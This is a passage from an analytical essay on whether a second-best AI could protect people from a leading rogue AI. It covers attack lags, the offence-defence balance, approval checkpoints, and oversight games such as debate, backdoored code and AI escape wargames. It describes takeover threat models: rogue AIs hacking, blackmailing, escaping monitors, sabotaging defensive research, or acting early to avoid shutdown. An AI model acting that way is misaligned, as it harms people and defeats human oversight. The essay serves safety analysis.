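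AISI and its American counterpart have since tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

The second-best AI is usually another company's closed model, which trails the leader by much less than open-weight models do. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on Epoch's index with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. At 14 points a year, one point is less than four weeks of progress.

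First place also changes often. GPT-4 held it for about a year, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and models have held it for a median of about seven weeks. These figures count models, so a change of lead can be between two models from the same company. On Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 together led for 200 days, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. OpenAI's o3 overtook Gemini 16 days later.

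With these lags, the model gives the shortest attack a follower could survive. The table uses 30-day months and two assumed defence times, because nobody has measured how long defence takes.

| Example | Lag | Attack must take more than this if defence takes 3 days | And if defence takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI behind Google, spring 2025 | 16 days | 19 days | 46 days |
| Median time at the top of Epoch's index | 49 days | 52 days | 79 days |
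| Best open-weight models on Epoch's index | 120 days | 123 days | 150 days |
| GLM-5.2 on AISI's simulated attacks | 210 days | 213 days | 240 days |

A follower survives a 30-day attack only if it is as close to the leader as OpenAI was to Google and has the quick defence. All of the followers survive if the attack takes two years. Kokotajlo and Davidson's disagreement about a six-month lag was largely about how long an attack would take.

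Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that people could slow the attack by limiting the AIs' resources. In their example, the leader's attack takes 100 units of time. The follower lags by 51 units and its defence takes 50, so the defence is ready at 101, one unit too late. If scarce resources make attack and defence each take 50% longer but the lag stays the same, the attack takes 150 units and the defence is ready at 126.

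This works only if defence is faster than attack to begin with. Slowing both by a factor of *k* saves the follower when

*k* × (AT − DT) > LT

With an attack of 30 days, a defence of 20 and a lag of 120, *k* has to be more than 12. If defence takes longer than attack, no amount of slowing is enough. The formula also applies when attacks and defences speed up. Faster AIs shorten both, but the lag doesn't shrink unless the follower's developer speeds up as well.

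### Release dates hide part of the lag

All these figures compare models that people outside the company could test. Epoch warns that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For instance, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If the leader keeps a model private for 90 days and the follower publishes immediately, an apparent lag of 120 days is really 210. If the follower has the unreleased model instead, the real lag is shorter than it appears.

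A leading AI preparing to attack might never appear on a public index, because its developer might still be testing it or using it privately to build the next one. The seven-week estimate covers only public leads, and a hostile leader's private lead could be much longer.

Secrecy could also lengthen the lag. Some developers train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The Decoder suggests distillation may help explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. A follower that relied on distillation would fall further behind once the leader stopped giving outsiders access to its best model.

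### When a small lag crosses a threshold

A lag of a few weeks can matter a great deal if the leader gains a decisive ability in that time. One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. In AISI's April 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts.

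Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which typically got halfway through the chain, in February. About two months later, in April, it announced Mythos Preview, which finished the chain in 3 out of 10 attempts. An attacker whose goal is at the end of the chain may gain little by getting halfway. Ten attempts are too few to establish a reliable success rate, since 3 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

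Small differences in skill add up over a long attack. An AI that gets each step right 96% of the time completes 32 steps in a row in about 27% of attempts (0.96³²). At 90% per step, it succeeds in only about 3%.

Real models don't fail so evenly. GLM-5.2 progressed much like Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but then it stalled. AISI can't tell from this result whether GLM-5.2 lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. Either way, a follower can match the leader on the early steps and still lack an ability it needs to finish.

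The type of failure also determines whether a cheap follower can make up for weakness with extra attempts. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run of the simulation cost $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 71 runs of V4-Pro would cost about as much as one Opus run. If a weaker model had a 3% chance of finishing each run, it would have an 88% chance of finishing at least once in 71 independent attempts. If it always got stuck at the same step, it would never finish. Repeated attempts suit defenders better than attackers, who risk setting off alarms each time they fail. A defender who searches its own software for flaws and finds none loses only the money spent on the search.

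OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and it became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Both models were released that month. The open-weight models in AISI's July comparison had not yet completed one of these attacks. The simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alerts, so a model that completes it might still fail against a well-defended company.

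The Lag-Attack-Defence model does not include such thresholds, because in the model a finished defence holds no matter how capable the attacker is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein contrast this with an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his example, one project is six months ahead of another. An AI takes nine months to go from human level to a "crossover point", after which it drives most of its own improvement, and another three months to become strongly superintelligent. The leader is strongly superintelligent by month 12, but the follower doesn't reach the crossover point until month 15. The capability gap therefore becomes enormous even though the lag stays at six months.

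Bostrom's argument matters if greater capability can break a finished defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave that open and suggest replacing certain outcomes with probabilities. If the leader spends *C*₁ of computing power on the conflict and the follower spends *C*₂, the leader's chance of winning could be

*C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*)

where *m* measures how decisive an advantage in computing power is. A leader that spends four times as much wins 80% of the time if *m* is 1 and 94% if *m* is 2. They also consider a formula based on the difference in spending, which has the same shape as the Elo formula. On either version a close follower could lose despite finishing its defence in time, and a distant one could occasionally win.

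### Defences that exist before the attack

In the basic model, the follower can't begin its defence until its own takeoff is over. People don't have to wait that long. They can fix software, secure laboratories and install air filters years earlier, and programmes such as Project Glasswing already give defenders a head start. With a head start of *H*, the leader wins only if

AT < LT + DT − *H*

If an attack needs 30 days, a defence needs 20 and the follower lags the leader by 120, the leader finishes its takeoff on day 0 and attacks on day 30, but the follower's defence isn't ready until day 140. The defence needs a head start of 110 days, so someone else working at the follower's speed has to begin it by day 10. If people with older AIs work at a tenth of that speed, the defence takes them 200 days, and they have to start 170 days before the leader finishes its takeoff.

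If they succeed, the lag no longer matters for that attack. The follower has to start from the beginning on any attack that nobody prepared for, and it is then behind the leader by the full lag.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that the follower starts its defence as soon as it can, whether or not it has noticed a threat. A real AI might be working for a bank or a hospital until someone gave it a reason to stop. Suppose an attack will be ready on day 30, the lag is 10 days and the defence takes 15 days to prepare. If the follower starts as soon as it can, on day 10, the defence is ready on day 25. If it waits for the first visible sign of the attack, on day 20, the defence is ready on day 35, five days too late. The second of the five conditions, noticing in time, can therefore decide the result even when the lag is short.

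### Leaders that do not know they lead

The basic model's leader always attacks. In later versions, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let each AI weigh the likely results and choose. Let *W* be the value to the leader of a successful attack, *F* the value of a failed one and *N* the value of not attacking. The leader attacks if its chance of success is above

(*N* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

With *W* at 100, *N* at 50 and *F* at 40, a 17% chance of success is enough to make an attack worthwhile for the leader. If other AIs responded to a failed attack by cutting off trade or retaliating, and this lowered *F* to 0, the leader would need a 50% chance. But if a failed attack left the leader no worse off than peace, any chance of success would make an attack worth trying.

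Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also let either AI attack or defend. If the leader is defending itself, the follower's attack has to overcome the lag, so it succeeds only if AT + LT < DT. Attacking also risks leaving the follower undefended when the leader's attack arrives, so they think the follower will rarely strike first.

This makes an AI more cautious if it doesn't know which position it is in. In one of their examples, an AI knows that it and its rival are six months apart but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. An attack takes two months and a defence three. If the AI is ahead, its attack succeeds, because the rival needs nine months to defend itself (six to catch up and three to mount the defence). If the AI is behind, its attack fails if the rival defends, and the AI is destroyed if the rival attacks. An attack that would certainly succeed for an AI that knew it was ahead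 now has at most a 50% chance of success.

An AI has good reason to doubt that it leads, because the top of Epoch's index changes often and companies keep some models to themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would increase that doubt by limiting what each AI can learn about its opponents. They admit that this may seem backwards to political scientists, who often expect better information to prevent wars. Goldstein later argued that poor information would make war between AIs and people more likely. The arguments differ because the earlier model rules out bargaining. Uncertainty may deter two AIs from attacking each other if they can't make a deal, but if they can, it may prevent them from agreeing on terms. Hiding information about the leader would also make it harder for a protective second-best AI to see an attack coming.

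### Attacks that must defeat everyone

A leader that wants sole power has to disable all its rivals, so AT < LT + DT has to hold for each of them. It also has to divide its resources among the attacks, which makes each one slower. If it has an 80% chance of beating any one rival, independently of the others, its chance of beating all of them is about 51% with three rivals and about 11% with ten.

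The weak point is again the assumption that the rivals are independent. If all ten run on the same cloud software and the leader finds a flaw in it, beating ten may be little harder than beating one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend variety, so that different AIs have different weaknesses. They see two drawbacks. With more AI projects, humanity would find it harder to decide not to build power-seeking AIs at all, or to detect and disable the dangerous ones. And if the AIs are very different, a method that aligns one may not work on another.

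The leader may not need to beat every rival. If one of its ten rivals would defend people and the other nine are indifferent to them, disabling the defender may be enough to leave people unprotected. The leader's chance of success is then 80% again, however many other AIs survive.

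## Defending the world against a rogue AI

To protect people from the leading AI, a second-best AI has to survive an attack and also keep the leader out of power grids, hospitals, banks and biological laboratories, most of which belong to someone else. Steven Byrnes (2022), an AI safety researcher, argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail at this in many scenarios.

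He argues that attack may be easier than defence. People may not trust a good AGI enough to let it act, and it may lack the resources it needs. Stopping one rogue AGI is also not enough if people can keep building others. None of these problems depends on the rogue AI being more intelligent than the defender, so an equally capable defender could still lose.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. The remaining options he considers are drastic: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, letting friendly AGIs defend people without giving people the power to correct them, or building a vast defence system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these, partly because responsible developers would hesitate to use their AGIs aggressively and partly because mistakes could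 be disastrous. An AGI that nobody could correct could act without permission, but people would have no way to fix it if its goals turned out to be wrong.

### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

The ease of attack compared with defence is called the offence-defence balance, and security scholars often express it as a ratio of spending. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a fixed ratio implies that the attacker would need exactly $6 million against a defender who spent $2 million. They let the ratio vary instead. If *D* is what the defender spends and *A*(*D*) is the least an attacker can spend to reach a given level of success, their measure is

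*D* / *A*(*D*)

A higher number means an easier attack.

A wall shows why the number can change. Attackers can go around a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with the Maginot Line, France's fortifications along part of its eastern border. France did not extend them along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. If both sides had had twice the resources, the defence might have done better.

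In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of both ground invasions and cyberattacks, further investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low, because the attacker gets better at finding gaps, but helps the defender once investment is high, because the defender starts to run out of gaps to close.

A simpler example gives the same result. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side finds each flaw with the same probability, independently of the other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can break in if it finds any flaw the defender missed.

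| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance that the attacker can break in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI to act like extra investment because it lets both sides find more flaws and deploy more weapons. In the example, better AI for both sides therefore makes the program less safe at first and safer later, and it is hard to tell which half of the table applies at a given time.

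In the lower half, the capability gap between the two AIs matters little. If the defender finds 99% of the flaws, an attacker that finds all 20 can break in 18.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for an attacker only as good as the defender. Buterin hopes for this situation in software, but it requires a defender that can find almost every flaw. If the leading AI discovers a new kind of flaw that the second-best AI can't recognise, the defender may never get near 99%.

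Garfinkel and Dafoe think the same pattern may hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. If defenders had closed nearly every gap in one domain, a leading AI could therefore attack in another.

Tabarrok (2023) is more optimistic in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*. He starts from an imagined online argument in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun tells a worried opponent, "My good AI will take down your rogue AI." As evidence that the balance between offense and defense is stable, Tabarrok uses a graph of death rates in conflicts, which has no obvious long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for instance, made it far easier to destroy a city, but governments responded with deterrence, so the number of deaths is a poor measure of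 how easy attacking became.

### A hundred attempts

Suppose a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each attack. If an attacker makes 100 attempts with independent outcomes, the defence has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of stopping them all. To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt. Even then, it would have only about a 37% chance of stopping all of 1,000 attempts.

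Real attempts are often not independent. At one extreme, they all succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a defence contains a flaw that any attempt would exploit, and no attempt can succeed without it. Each attempt still has a 1% chance of success, but the defence survives all 100 attempts 99% of the time, because repeated attempts don't improve the attacker's odds.

An attacker that learns from its failures does much better than one whose attempts are independent. If its chance of success starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, the defence has about a 0.2% chance of surviving 100 attempts.

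Failures can also expose the attacker. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *q* the chance that defenders catch and disable the attacker after a failed attempt. Each attempt ends the contest if it succeeds, with probability *s*, or if it fails and the defenders catch the attacker, with probability (1 − *s*)*q*. Otherwise the attacker tries again. Its chance of ever succeeding is therefore

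*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

With *s* at 1% and *q* at 10%, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is about 9%, even if it can keep trying forever. If *q* is 50%, the chance falls to 2%. So a defence that catches intruders can be much stronger than you would expect from how often it blocks them.

Some failed attempts don't expose the AI, though. An AI can search its own copy of a program for flaws without touching anyone else's computer. Defenders may also catch one copy of the leading AI and leave thousands of others running. And if 100 different rogue AIs each make one attempt, catching each one after it fails doesn't stop the next, so the chance of surviving all 100 attempts is 37% again.

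In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an essay they wrote partly with AI, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) think early attempts by a rogue AI are plausible. A careful AI might avoid attempts that were likely to fail, but an AI might still act early if it expected its developers to shut it down, misjudged its chances, or wanted something less than control of the world. Barten and Martin expect such an AI to rely on cyberattacks against power, finance and communications, attempts to obtain known pathogens, and blackmail.

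A failed attack would warn people and might persuade them to give the defender the trust and resources that Byrnes fears it would lack. In the discussion that Kokotajlo started about Buterin's essay, Yudkowsky doubted that disasters have this effect. He pointed out that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to end laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous.

### Laws that bind only the defender

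A rogue AI can copy itself onto any server it can break into, hire people with stolen money and manipulate officials. Barten and Martin argue that a defensive AI would not have the same freedom, because its owners would be liable if it broke the law. How much it could do would depend on who ran it:

| Who runs the defensive AI | What it may do |
|---|---|
| A security company | Defend its clients' systems, with few powers outside them |
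| The police | Act against lawbreakers, but only within the state's territory |
| An army | Act abroad, but normally not against its own citizens, and at the risk of war |
| A security service | Act secretly, with a risk of escalation if another country finds out |
| A head of government | Whatever the constitution allows |

The police could do nothing about a leading AI that gained power entirely by persuasion, without breaking any laws. They might also need the cooperation of the AI's owner, who might support the takeover. Barten and Martin note that some people already think a society run by AI would be better or is inevitable.

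The defender also has some legal advantages. It could openly use bank accounts, staff and public communication channels, and work with the authorities. The leading AI would have these advantages too if its developer and government still trusted it, as in AI 2027.

Rules can also stop a defender in an emergency, as usage rules did during the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. A government could grant a defensive AI wider powers in advance. But Barten and Martin worry that those powers could themselves be dangerous, and that legislators would be unlikely to approve them without more public concern about AI. If legislators wait until an attack begins, the delay adds to whatever lag the defender already has.

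For these reasons, Barten and Martin favour several imperfect layers of defence, but they recognise that winning in one domain might be enough for a rogue AI to take over.

### Copying the winning strategy

In most of these examples, the attacker and defender have comparable resources, but a defender with far more resources may be able to overcome many of its disadvantages. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explored this possibility in 2019 under the name "the strategy-stealing assumption".

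The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, the board game on which Jones trained his AIs. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone in Hex never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

Christiano applied a similar idea to influence over the future. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and 99 groups of people control 1% each. If every group can use any strategy the AI can, each should do as well as the AI, and people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. A plan to make money or build factories gives the AI no lasting advantage if everyone else can do the same.

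The second-best AI would help by finding and carrying out those strategies for people. It doesn't need to be the most capable system if it can copy what the leader does. But the argument is strongest if people's AIs are about as capable as the unaligned one, because a group that copies a strategy badly won't keep its share.

Christiano listed several exceptions himself, and thought the most important was that alignment might be hard. If every highly capable AI ends up wanting paperclips, building one is a good strategy for someone who wants paperclips but a terrible one for everybody else. People's values might also change in ways they would not endorse now. In the discussion that followed, he added that an AI might gain a one-time advantage by caring more about the long term than people do, and that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at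 the time.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, added that an AI that defers to people may repeat their mistakes and may be unable to use a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that people wouldn't have to approve every step for its own sake. They could want the AI to gather resources and keep people in control, and decide later what to do with those resources. This requires the AI to reliably understand what "in control" means to them.

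Copying also does little against an attack that destroys what the defender wants to protect. If the leading AI releases a plague, the second-best AI needs a vaccine or clean air rather than a plague of its own, and these may take longer to produce than the disease. It also can't copy a strategy that it never sees or that ends the contest at once.

How AI capabilities grow also affects whether people can keep their share. Buterin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. A leader that is 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. But if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. For example, if an AI that is twice as capable grows at twice the percentage rate, a leader that starts at 1.1 will have reached 110 by the time a follower that starts at 1 reaches 10. In Buterin's worst case, one AI makes a sudden leap, such as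 finding a way to multiply computing power by 100, and uses it to find the next improvements before anyone else can.

### What Buterin's defence depends on

Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* makes a more concrete version of this case, in which air filters, virus detectors and secure software improve along with the attacker's weapons. He says these defences will succeed only if local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control run physical security, the leading AI can't hack all their defences at once, and it doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

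Buterin thinks the first of these could go either way, depending on whether governments all buy their security systems from one supplier or choose a mix of local and open-source technology. For the third, he proposes giving people AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an analyser that was only slightly less capable. An app in Taiwan already scans messages on people's phones for scams and rumours. He accepts that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult on AI 2027's timeline, but thinks it might be enough to protect politicians, civil servants and a few people in companies.

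In the discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo replied that in AI 2027's race ending nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, added that AIs would develop the defensive technology, and that in the scenario all the best ones are allied. If an air filter or virus detector threatened their plans, they could produce a poor version or fail to invent it at all.

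Davidson thought people might notice if an AI withheld its best defensive ideas. A developer could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the developer would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI not to do it again. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant. He compared it to OpenAI's failure to pursue the corporate reforms that outside experts might recommend, which few people treat as proof of bad intentions. A second-best AI from another developer could make a third list, which would help if the two AIs weren't allied and didn't share blind spots.

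Buterin also wants defences that protect potential victims directly, instead of a powerful authority that hunts down attackers, because a hostile AI could take over that authority. Kokotajlo agrees that direct protection is preferable but thinks it is sometimes impractical. He points out that societies reduce murder by catching murderers rather than giving everyone body armour. He thinks the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned, although it may be tolerable if weaker ones aren't. If direct protection is impractical, the second-best AI would have to find and disable the more capable one, which would require much more trust and legal authority than installing air filters.

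### Slowing the attacker with checkpoints

People can require approvals that take time no matter how intelligent the applicant is. A power company might require two employees with physical keys to approve a dangerous command, or a laboratory might wait a set period before making a risky substance. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates how such checkpoints affect agents of different intelligence.

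Each simulated agent tries to make discoveries by testing ideas one at a time. In the main digital scenario, 100 ideas are potentially useful, though many turn out not to help, and another 900 are certain to be useless. The agent starts with about 10 of the 100 already confirmed. It can't test some of the others until it has confirmed the ideas they build on. Every test takes one unit of time, whether or not it succeeds.

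An agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available idea. The rest of the time it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the available ideas would succeed, its chance of picking a successful one is

β + (1 − β)*r*

Luuk's "superintelligent" agent has a β of 0.9 and his "regular" agent a β of 0.1. If one idea in 20 would succeed, their chances of picking a successful one are 90.5% and 14.5%, so the superintelligent agent succeeds about 6 times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, this ratio approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9. If every idea works, the advantage disappears, because even a random choice succeeds.

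Luuk calls this advantage the intelligence multiplier. In the simulation, it is the average time the weaker agent takes to complete all the discoveries open to it, divided by the superintelligent agent's average time. A multiplier of 77 means that the weaker agent took 77 times as long on average. The multiplier doesn't measure the agents' relative power or their odds of winning a fight.

He then added ten checkpoints to ideas on which many others depended, so that testing each of these ideas took 20 units of time instead of one. He ran each scenario 100 times, with these average results:

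| | Without checkpoints | With checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly random agent's time | 814 | 927 |
| Regular agent's time | 90.3 | 146 |
| Superintelligent agent's time | 10.5 | 51.5 |
| Multiplier against the nearly random agent | 77.2 | 18.0 |
| Multiplier against the regular agent | 8.6 | 2.8 |

The large drop from 77 to 18 comes from a comparison with an agent that chooses at random more than 99.9% of the time. A second-best AI nearly as capable as the leader would act far less randomly, so the drop from 8.6 to 2.8 is more relevant.

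Even this drop exaggerates how much the checkpoints would help a rival. The checkpoints made the superintelligent agent take nearly five times as long and the regular agent only 1.6 times as long, mainly because the superintelligent agent wasted little time without them. But the superintelligent agent still finished first, and its lead grew from about 80 units of time to about 95. In a race to attack or defend, that lead matters more than the ratio of their times.

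The checkpoints would help more if they delayed only the attacker. If people authorised the regular agent in advance, it could finish its defence in 90.3 units, but the superintelligent agent would need only 51.5 to prepare an attack, so the defence would still come too late. On a rough calculation from Luuk's averages, each checkpoint would have to take about 38 units instead of 20 for the two to finish together. People would also have to authorise the right agent.

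In a scenario based on physical experiments, where each test took 100 units of time, checkpoints reduced the regular agent's disadvantage from 8.9 times to 5.5 times. They also raised the superintelligent agent's average time from 979 units to 1,846. Even without checkpoints, the slow tests delayed it far more than the digital checkpoints did, which supports Luuk's recommendation that dangerous digital actions should require a physical step.

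The simulation assumes that checkpoints hold against a more intelligent AI, so it can't show that they would. No agent can break into a checkpoint, forge an approval or persuade an official to skip the wait. The agents also run separately and never attack, copy or obstruct each other. Greater intelligence makes them faster, but they all eventually make roughly the same number of discoveries, so the superintelligent agent can't invent a weapon that the others could never have imagined. Luuk repeated the experiment with four different sets of random numbers and got similar results, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't make the assumptions more realistic.

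Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration and acknowledges that it leaves out competitive races. He also accepts that controls would ultimately be futile if every complex system had a flaw that led to critical powers and a superintelligent AI could always find it. He answers that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee success, because the AI would also need access to the flaw and enough time to use it before anyone responded.

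A second-best AI could help people respond in that time by examining a request while it waited at a checkpoint, comparing it with the applicant's past behaviour and warning the people who held the keys. It would only have to recognise a dangerous request before the waiting period ended, even if the leading AI finished its research first.

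## Games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one

An AI that inspects requests at a checkpoint is useful only if it can tell when a more capable AI is hiding something. Scalable oversight is the general problem of how people, or weaker AIs, can supervise a system that outperforms them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's success depends on the capability gap between it and its opponent. They had up to 14 language models play four games against each other. In each game, the overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent that is trying to defeat it. The models played both roles.

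Each model had three Elo ratings. Its general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The researchers calculated the other two from the results of each game, one for the model as overseer and one for it as opponent. The Elo formula predicts the winner from the game ratings alone. The gap between a second-best AI and the leader in a particular game can therefore be very different from the gap in their general ratings.

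### A floor and a ceiling

Engels and colleagues' central idea is that general capability improves play only between a floor and a ceiling. Below some minimum, a model can't play the game at all. A toddler loses every game of chess, and so does a slightly cleverer toddler. Above some maximum, there is nothing left to learn. Between the two, the researchers assume a straight line:

game rating = floor + slope × (general rating − minimum)

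The researchers first tried this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. They asked models to write programs that played the game. The weakest models' programs were about equally bad. Above that level, programs improved steadily with model capability until the models found the winning method, after which further capability made no difference. A few of the weaker models didn't fit this pattern.

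The slope is the number of points a model gains at the game for each extra point of general rating. It can differ between the two roles, so the same gap in general rating can have little effect in one game and decide the outcome of another. Suppose the overseer has a general rating of 1,200 and its opponent 1,400, and that two models rated 1,000 would be evenly matched. If only overseers get better at the game as their general rating rises, with a slope of one, this overseer is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time. If only opponents get better, with the same slope, the opponent is 400 points ahead and the overseer wins 9% of the time. If both roles improve equally but stop improving at a general rating of 1,100, each side wins half the time.

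The overseer's chance of success can also change while the general gap between the models stays the same. If both models improve by 400 points, that chance rises from 76% to 97% in the game where improvement helps the overseer more, and falls from 9% to 1% in the game where it helps the opponent more. So keeping a second-best AI a fixed distance behind the leader doesn't guarantee that it will remain a useful overseer.

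### Debate, code inspection, Mafia and wargames

In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer, called the judge, decides which is right. Some of the questions are about an article that the judge can't see. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges chose the right answer more often, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, probably because extra skill improves the case for the truth as well as the case against it. Two other sets of questions gave similar results. On a fourth, greater capability didn't help either role much.

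In code inspection, by contrast, opponents gained much more from general capability than inspectors did. In this game, the opponent adds a hidden fault to a program and another model inspects the code. The fault has to leave the program passing its usual tests, make it fail on an input the opponent has chosen, and escape the inspector's notice. More capable opponents gained mainly by producing more faults that worked. Their working faults were no more likely to escape notice than those of less capable opponents. Even the strongest opponents won only about half their games against the weakest inspectors.

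In the party game Mafia, one of six players is secretly a killer, and the other five try to identify the killer through discussion. Models improved in both roles, but faster as investigators. *WOLF* (2025) reviews earlier studies of similar games and reports that models lied convincingly but were poor at detecting lies. Both findings can be true, because a model can be a poor investigator and still be improving faster in that role than as a liar.

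In the wargame, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays the monitor trying to contain it. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the story and decides after five simulated months whether the AI has escaped. More capable monitors did better, but more capable escapers did about as well as weaker ones. The researchers changed the rules to try to give more capable escapers a larger advantage, but this had little effect. The narrator may be unable to reward plans it can't understand, so a more capable AI might have a larger advantage outside the game.

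### Chains of overseers

People could also try to cross a large capability gap in several smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Such a chain might help with the first of the five conditions by giving people a second-best AI that they have reason to trust, but only if every step succeeds.

Engels and colleagues estimated how often a chain would succeed when the final opponent was 400 general points above the first overseer. For each game, they used the number of links that gave the best result.

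| Game | Overseers, as capability rises | Opponents, as capability rises | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Improve | Stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Improve faster than opponents | Improve | 13.5% |
| Code inspection | Improve slightly | Improve steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improve | Stay about the same | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would get half of all single debates right, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks. Random play almost never wins the other games. Wargames have the lowest figure even though added capability helps the monitors more than it helps their opponents. The monitors must therefore start well behind, and their faster improvement has to make up that deficit before it gives them an advantage.

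None of these figures is close to the safety standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. If a chain had to succeed against two leading AIs in turn, even debate's 51.7% success rate would fall to about 27%. If the chance of permanently losing control were only 1% a month, people would have about an even chance of still having control after 69 months.

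The researchers' formula shows why adding links helps at first and then hurts. In an example game where both roles have a slope of 1, the final opponent is 500 points above the first overseer in general rating and 300 points above it in game rating. If they play each other directly, the overseer has a 15.1% chance of winning.

With two links, the first overseer faces a middle model whose general rating is only 250 points higher. The middle model's game rating is 250 points below the final opponent's, which puts it 50 points above the overseer's and gives the overseer a 42.9% chance of winning. If the overseer wins, the middle model oversees the final opponent, whose game rating is again 50 points above its overseer's. The chance of winning both games is 0.429², or 18.4%.

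| Links | Overseer's lead in each game | Chance of success in each link | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | −50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | +33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | +75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |
| 10 | +150 | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Adding a second link improves the overseer's position by 250 points, a third by only 83 and a fourth by 42. Each new link is also another chance to fail. The overseer's lead can't exceed 200 points in this example, however small the steps, because that is its advantage over an equally capable opponent. A 200-point lead gives the overseer a 76% chance of winning at each link, so a long enough chain will almost certainly fail.

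Chains work much better in games that strongly favour overseers. If the game gap is still 300 points but the general gap is 800, four links are best and succeed 52% of the time. Since the game gap hasn't changed, the opponent's extra 300 points of general capability give it no extra skill at this game. The models in the middle of the chain are therefore weaker opponents for overseers of their own level, which makes the more capable opponent easier to oversee.

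If the game favours opponents at equal capability, a chain of overseers only adds ways to fail. When the opponent leads by 300 points in general capability and 500 in the game, oversight succeeds 5.3% of the time with one step and 1.4% with two. In code inspection, opponents start behind but improve faster than overseers, so two steps work best for a middle range of gaps and one step works best for larger ones.

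The calculation assumes that a model is trustworthy once its overseer has won. But detecting misalignment doesn't remove it, just as identifying the killer in Mafia doesn't change the killer's goals. Developers would have to correct the model and verify the correction before letting it oversee anything. If they wrongly concluded that the correction had worked, the next overseer would itself be misaligned and might help the stronger model it was meant to oversee. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that the links in a real chain of oversight may depend on each other, as they would if successive models shared the same blind spots.

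### Beyond the models they tested

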